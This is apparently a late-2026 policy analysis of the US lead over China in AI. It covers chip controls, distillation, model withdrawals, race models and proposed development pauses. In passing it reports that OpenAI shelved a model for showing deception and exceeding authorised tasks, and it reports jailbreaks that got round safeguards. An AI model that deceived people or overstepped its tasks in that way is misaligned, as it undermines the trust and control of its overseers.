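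The immediate costs fall mostly on companies outside the United States. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Nvidia had already told its cloud partners in early November to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes a reaction that the requirement "will definitely hurt business". China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures as soon as BIS released the rule (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

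How long losing access to chips rented abroad would delay China depends on their share of its compute, for which there is no public figure. If they make up a quarter and compute grows tenfold a year, losing them all would set China back about a month and a half. If they make up half, the delay would be 3.6 months. Individual companies could suffer more. Moonshot, for example, expects longer gaps between its releases.

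### Copied answers

A developer can also benefit from American chips by copying models trained on them. In distillation, the developer writes a large number of questions and tasks, sends them to a stronger model, and trains its own model to imitate the best answers. This saves much of the cost of reinforcement learning, where a model often learns little from hard tasks because it seldom succeeds at them.

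DeepSeek showed how well a model can learn from another model's outputs when it introduced R1 in January 2025. Its researchers trained two versions of a model with 32 billion parameters. The version trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47% on a mathematics competition. The version trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, scored 73%. DeepSeek was copying its own model, which is common and legal. The dispute is about copying a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use.

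Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have also condemned the practice. The White House science office published a memo on the practice, and the office's head, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips.

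Chinese developers have disputed some of this. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of their 2025 article in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that its training data came from the web and so included text written by other AI models. But Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's developers depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut.

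Nobody has published a figure for how much of China's progress comes from distillation, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.5 after American companies improved their defences suggests that distillation matters. But copying can't easily explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than every American model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October. Distillation also requires a strong model to start from and compute to train it on the copied answers, so Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to limit distillation too.

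The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and tasks for AI agents. Anthropic blocks Claude from helping with advanced attacks, so Moonshot would have had few examples of them to copy. K3's weak hacking results are therefore a partial test of whether such blocks limit what rivals can copy.

This explanation fits K3, but GLM-5.2 was closer to American models in hacking than overall. If distillation generally missed hacking skills, GLM-5.2 should have been further behind in hacking. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking skills than Z.ai did. It is also unclear how much Moonshot could have copied from Fable, as alleged, because Anthropic switched Fable off for everyone between 12 June and 1 July and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July.

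In the simple model's earlier example, a tenth of the leader's effective compute leaks to the follower, which shortens the lead by 3.6 months. That fraction was invented, so the example shows only that distillation could matter as much as the chip rules.

American companies have to do most of the work of preventing distillation. They can close suspicious accounts, verify customers' identities and show less of a model's reasoning, though paying customers may want to see it. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation is illegal and to help companies share information about attackers. A bill on the subject passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously. A law would do little against a developer in China, but it could deter the companies that resell accounts.

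Anthropic says Chinese developers also use American models as tools in their own research, for example to write code. This is even harder to recognise, because the American models' answers don't have to end up in the model being developed. Preventing it would mean controlling who may use American models at all.

### American models under licence

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The reported reason was cybersecurity rather than copying. Someone had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, which gave access to hacking abilities such as finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it withdrew both models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski,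 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

After the letter, Anthropic could no longer use location to tell whether the licence requirement applied to a user. An online service can use a network address or a bank card to estimate where a user is, but neither shows the user's nationality. The requirement also covered foreign citizens working legally in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. When a company builds a model into its own product, Anthropic may not know who the users are.

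A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. Anthropic restored international access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

Customers lost access without warning and usually had no right to compensation. Businesses that had built the models into their daily work were interrupted in the middle of tasks. Allied governments were not exempt at first. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

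Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to frontier models with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to other countries in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Few countries can build their own frontier models, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind them. A cheaper precaution is to keep an open-weight model ready, and the best of those are Chinese. Restrictions meant to protect American technology could therefore lead customers to use Chinese models.

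Legal commentators say this was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, that threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. BIS formally removed the classification for model weights in November, but it still has the general power it used in June. OpenAI and other developers now face a similar risk, and some have reportedly agreed to let the government approve who may use their most advanced models.

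The withdrawal had no visible effect on the measured lead, because it didn't change the models' release dates. At most, it denied would-be copiers access for 19 days.

### Models that nobody can recall

All these measures are weaker when a comparable open-weight model exists. Its users don't need an account and can remove the safeguards, and a developer can distil it without a supplier noticing. The US government faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it treated strong encryption as a munition. The methods spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had dropped most of the controls by 2000.

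Withholding an American model therefore delays only people who can't get something comparable elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a model around this point. It compares sophisticated adversaries, such as state-backed hackers, with defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. Adversaries may steal a withheld model, distil it or use a foreign one. Defenders often can't. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ, the share still without one after t years is

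e^(−λt),

and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates give an average wait of 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. After a year of withholding, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still be without a substitute. Releasing the model would then help more defenders than adversaries.

A short lead makes the difference larger. Open-weight models have recently lagged by four months. If adversaries wait that long on average for a substitute, only 5% of them still lack one after a year. Withholding the model for a year would mostly delay defenders who can't use the open-weight version.

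An alternative is to give selected defenders the model first and release it to everyone later. Commey assumes that they need about five months on average to put protection in place. With a six-month head start, defenders have a 60% chance of finishing before adversaries find a substitute if adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find one, and a 43% chance if they take four months.

This doesn't prove that developers should publish their models. Ordinary criminals often have no other way to get such abilities, so withholding a model delays them almost completely. Nobody can take back a published model that turns out to be dangerous. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, keeping control in 18% and publishing with few restrictions in 7%. When misuse was most severe, keeping control was best in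 38%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they changed a lot when Commey widened or narrowed the range of assumptions. Commey also assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, but an open-weight release reaches both on the same day.

Chips still matter when a model's weights are open. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, or the memory of about ten H200s. A hacking group could rent that many chips, but serving millions of customers would take many thousands.

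China could also limit access to its models. Anthropic says Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict future releases. American controls on models would then delay access for more people, and countries that had relied on Chinese models as a backup would lose that backup.

### The price of each step

The table compares the measures. The estimates in months come from the simple model with tenfold growth. The smuggling estimates are based on China having between one and six million H200s' worth of compute from other sources.

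| Step | Target | Enforceability | Burden on US firms | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Direct purchases | High, because few companies make the chips | Lost sales, which are small while other buyers want the chips | 2 to 7 if China loses three million H200s |
| Smuggling enforcement | Diverted chips | Moderate, because chips pass through several countries | Customer checks and halted deliveries | 0.8 to 3.6 if it stops a million H200s; the share it can stop is unknown |
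| Remote-access rule | Rented chips abroad | Untested before February 2027 | Customer checks and lost orders; foreign cloud companies lose more | Unknown; 1.5 if China rents a quarter of its compute |
| Measures against distillation | Answers from American models | Low, because copying looks like ordinary use | Identity checks and less useful products | Unknown |
| Model withdrawal, June 2026 | All foreign users | High for closed models, but only by cutting off everyone | Lost service and lost trust abroad | None visible |

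The cost per month of lead gained doesn't rise steadily with each step. Action against smugglers is probably the best value, because it mainly takes investigators and customer checks and makes the existing ban on chip sales more effective. The remote-access rule is harder to judge. If it gains a month and a half, the $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled business comes to about $8 billion per month, but some of that business may return, and other customers may rent the chips. The June withdrawal was the worst value for protecting the lead, though that wasn't its stated purpose.

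Each successive measure affects more people. A ban on chip sales applies to a few manufacturers, the remote-access rule to data centres around the world, and a control on models to every user. Checking more people costs more, and most of those checked turn out to have no connection with China.

Faster AI progress would also make each month of the US lead more expensive, even if no more technology leaked to China than before. With thirtyfold growth, the same customer checks and lost orders would gain the US about a third less time, so each month would cost almost 50% more.

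## How much of a short lead can be spent on safety?

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can stop improving its models and still be ahead when it resumes, as long as the pause is shorter than its lead. It can use the time to test a model, fix faults or protect the weights from theft. Many recent estimates put the US lead at four to eight months, which would be long enough for several rounds of testing but not for a year-long pause.

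In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole AI industry to slow down. *The Race to What* (Bauschard, 2026) describes his condition that developers in democracies can slow by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because slowing further could let those projects pull ahead.

By Amodei's own figures, the American lead over China is too short to provide the time he wants for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers used it for alignment (getting models to behave as intended). Parekh notes that in November Amodei put the lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, about half the time he wants. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped in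 May to secure through tighter export controls would be just long enough.

### A race in which caution costs speed

The best-known model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it as a game in which every developer moves once. Each developer has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The developer with the highest score builds the first transformative AI, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

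A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, and a disaster is worth nothing to anyone. The number e stands for enmity. It is 1 if a developer thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and 0 if it doesn't care who wins. When developers know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level of

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is the leader's margin over its nearest rival. If the leader took more precautions than this, the rival would do better by taking fewer and overtaking it.

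The result is easier to interpret in months. Suppose, with an invented figure, that making a model completely safe takes 12 months of work.

| Lead over nearest rival | Safety work and disaster risk, e = 1 | Safety work and disaster risk, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months, 67% | 8 months, 33% |
| 8 months | 8 months, 33% | 12 months, none |

With full enmity, the leader spends its whole lead on safety and no more, which is Amodei's limit. With less enmity, it can spend more time on safety than its lead, because the rival is careful too. The percentages depend on the assumption that each month of safety work removes the same amount of risk, so they are not estimates of the real danger.

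The formula uses the lead over the nearest rival in any country. In an essay covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei writes that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If one American company is two months ahead of another and eight months ahead of China, it has two months to spend on caution. Stricter export controls would not change that. To use more of the lead over China, American companies would have to slow down together, and Amodei acknowledges that some ways of doing so are legally difficult without government support.

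Later models change parts of this result. Armstrong and colleagues found that developers take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) on two companies that choose how fast to advance and share the same risk of disaster. They found that a slowdown is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. In a race with only one move, knowing that a rival is close gives a company a reason to take less care over safety. In a longer race, companies can also use that knowledge to check that a rival is keeping its promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh also found that the race can go on forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high.

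*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the obstacles to slowing down into impatience, the danger a developer imposes on others, and the contest for first place. A longer lead eases only the contest, because a company with no rivals would still be impatient and bear only part of the harm from an accident.

The length of the remaining race also matters. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers must complete a fixed number of steps, and those that ignore safety move faster but risk a setback of their own. Suppose a careless follower moves one and a half times as fast as a careful leader. If the leader has 12 months of work left, it needs a lead of more than six months to finish first. With 24 months left, it needs more than a year. A developer with a short lead could therefore stay careful near the end of a race and still finish first, but not throughout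 a long race, unless the careless follower has a setback.

Developers that are behind may be less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to what their opponents had just done. The players were volunteers with much less to lose than an AI company, but if developers behave the same way, a longer American lead could make American companies more careful and Chinese ones less so.

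### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law for frontier developers with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on how fast the frontier advances. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

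If work stopped completely during the wait and China carried on, a 60-day wait would use up a quarter of an eight-month lead, and a 90-day wait would use up three quarters of a four-month lead. The wait would recur with each much stronger model. The table shows how many waits a lead could cover if the leader never made up the lost time.

| What the follower does during each wait | 4-month lead | 8-month lead |
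|---|---|---|
| Keeps its full speed | 2 waits of 60 days or 1 of 90 | 4 waits of 60 days or 2 of 90 |
| Drops to half speed, because it has less to copy | 4 waits of 60 days or 2 of 90 | 8 waits of 60 days or 5 of 90 |
| Waits too, or can only copy | No limit | No limit |

How much of its lead the US loses by waiting therefore depends on why the lead is short. If China is close because it copies American models, waiting slows China too, but if it is close because of its own chips and methods, the US loses a full day of lead for each day it waits. If progress has sped up in both countries, a 60-day safety test uses a larger share of the lead than it used to, unless AI also speeds up testing.

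Researchers would also keep working during a wait and could keep using older models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Even without AI help, the company would progress at about half its present speed, so a 60- to 90-day wait would set it back at most 30 to 45 days, or between an eighth and a little over a third of the lead. The loss would approach the full 60 to 90 days as AI took over more of the research, which is the situation Amodei designed the wait for.

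Anthropic has adopted a much shorter delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it can still use the model for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that this would add up to only 84 days over six generations of models. He considers this hopelessly inadequate against a risk of human extinction, and thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

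The same 84 days would use up about a third of an eight-month lead and more than two thirds of a four-month one. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, longer than either lead. A developer that stopped completely for 60 days twice a year would have to move about one and a half times as fast as its rival the rest of the time to keep its lead. With two stops of 90 days, it would have to move almost twice as fast.

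Some safety work protects the lead as well as using it up. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, The Straits Times reported. A six-week delay uses up 23% of a six-month lead. If theft of the weights would erase that lead, the delay would save as much of the lead, on average, as it used if it cut the chance of theft by 23 percentage points.

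Holding back a release uses up even less of the lead. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse, according to Parekh. The company loses sales, but it can keep developing models, and competitors can't copy answers from a model they can't use.

### What companies and governments have done under pressure

In September 2026, while its rivals were close, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes a model that showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

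OpenAI's decision to hold the model back counts against the idea that a close race always leads companies to skip precautions. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since businesses would hesitate to buy an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that companies would take precautions against faults that only harm people who aren't customers.

Many employees of AI companies want governments to make slowing down easier. On 28 July, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei made his own appeal in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported it within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington called it a hoax, Parekh writes.

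The companies have done less on their own than their leaders recommend for everyone. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times attributed the difference to investor pressure to keep releasing models. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had briefly fallen below their initial price. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment that the company may extend.

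David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from competition. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most small ones. But a company approaching the frontier would face audits and possible bans on training just as it became a threat to Anthropic, and the export controls Amodei wants would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Sacks's objection is a reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the thresholds, but it doesn't show that the waits are unnecessary.

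The two governments have talked about risks without agreeing to slow down. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Nothing either government has announced limits how fast its companies develop models, so an American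 company that waited would lose as much of its lead as before.

### Does a longer lead make developers more careful?

Anthropic argued in May that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also thinks a large American lead gives Washington more influence over AI safety in China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

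Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful, so it matters who builds more powerful AI first. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These differences are real, but they concern the misuse of released models and are little evidence of whether a developer would lose control of a more powerful one.

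In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the more an American company believes that a Chinese victory would be a disaster, the higher its enmity, and the less careful either side can be with a given lead. Fear of China can therefore leave less time for safety even when the lead in months stays the same.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that pursuing a lead itself removes the safeguards. The paper uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can make itself secure by dismantling safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, though the moratorium did not become law. If each country removes rules because it fears the other, both end up less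 safe and neither gains a lasting lead.

Abiri disputes three assumptions behind this policy, one of which is that leads last. He notes that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, and argues that a temporary gain in speed can't justify a permanent loss of safety. Those percentages have the same flaw as Stanford HAI's 2.7%, but the better measures, which give the gap in months, also show China matching each new ability fairly quickly. However, American companies have kept adding new abilities as China matched the old ones, so the overall lead has lasted since 2023. A defender of deregulation could reply that deregulation helps renew the lead, even if no single advantage lasts.

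He also disputes the assumption that regulation slows innovation. Companies report that well-designed rules streamline their work, and research on environmental regulation has generally found small effects on competitiveness. This is a fair defence of audits and risk assessments, which can run alongside development, but a weak defence of a compulsory wait, which is meant to delay it.

Finally, Abiri disputes the assumption that deregulation improves national security. He thinks it would make it easier to launch cyberattacks, spread disinformation and build biological weapons, and would leave governments without the means to control more advanced systems. This objection holds even if the US keeps its lead, because some of the danger comes from its own models.

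Anthropic and Abiri agree that a close race discourages caution but disagree about whether a country with a longer lead would use it for safety. Amodei says the lead is usually six to twelve months at most. Anthropic's six-week delay and a single 14-day wait add up to eight weeks, or 15–31% of that, so at least one company is willing to give up some of the lead for safety. But American companies would still compete with each other if China fell further behind. A longer lead probably improves safety only if the law makes all of them use part of it for that purpose, and a government that removes such laws to gain a longer lead loses most of that benefit.

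A very long lead could give Americans more time for safety work, but it could also be dangerous if China thought it was running out of time to respond. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development if they believed American companies were close to a decisive advantage.

### Could an agreement with China make the lead matter less?

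If both countries wait for 60 days, the lead stays the same. An agreement to wait could therefore provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants, even if the US lead is shorter than that. On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. A week earlier, Amodei had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

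Beijing has its own reasons to want control over AI. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that hostile forces could use AI to threaten the country's political security. He named Claude and GPT as examples of models that could help find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. But Chinese officials and commentators reacted angrily to Amodei's proposal, which called for China's cooperation and also for Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

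China's commerce ministry said the September essay proved that the US was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's AI (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

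These critics have commercial and political interests too, but they have identified a real conflict in the plan. If its lead gives the United States time to be cautious, export controls add to that time, so Washington has a reason to tighten them before it slows down. But the same controls give Beijing less reason to cooperate. A freeze on both countries would also keep China behind for as long as it lasted. Some American critics have the opposite worry. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that slowing down would give China the lead. That could happen if the United States slowed alone, or if China cheated.

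China would probably want something in return for a freeze, and chips are the obvious offer. By the earlier estimate, about 212,000 extra H200s would move China forward by a month if it already had the equivalent of a million. If the United States planned to wait 60 days anyway, getting China to wait too would preserve two months of the US lead. The United States could then let China have those chips and still keep a month more of its lead than if it waited alone. But China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed.

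Any such exchange would depend on verification. Inspectors can count large data centres, but by Kaplan's figures a frontier model may need less than three months' training on about 32,000 H200s, and a country could hide a project of that size more easily than a much larger one. Companies also keep their strongest models private, so a government could not tell from public releases whether its rival had stopped. Evaluators with access to the companies could help, and Anthropic has admitted some from METR, but no Chinese developer is known to have given foreign evaluators the same access. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that secrecy may increase as the race gets closer.
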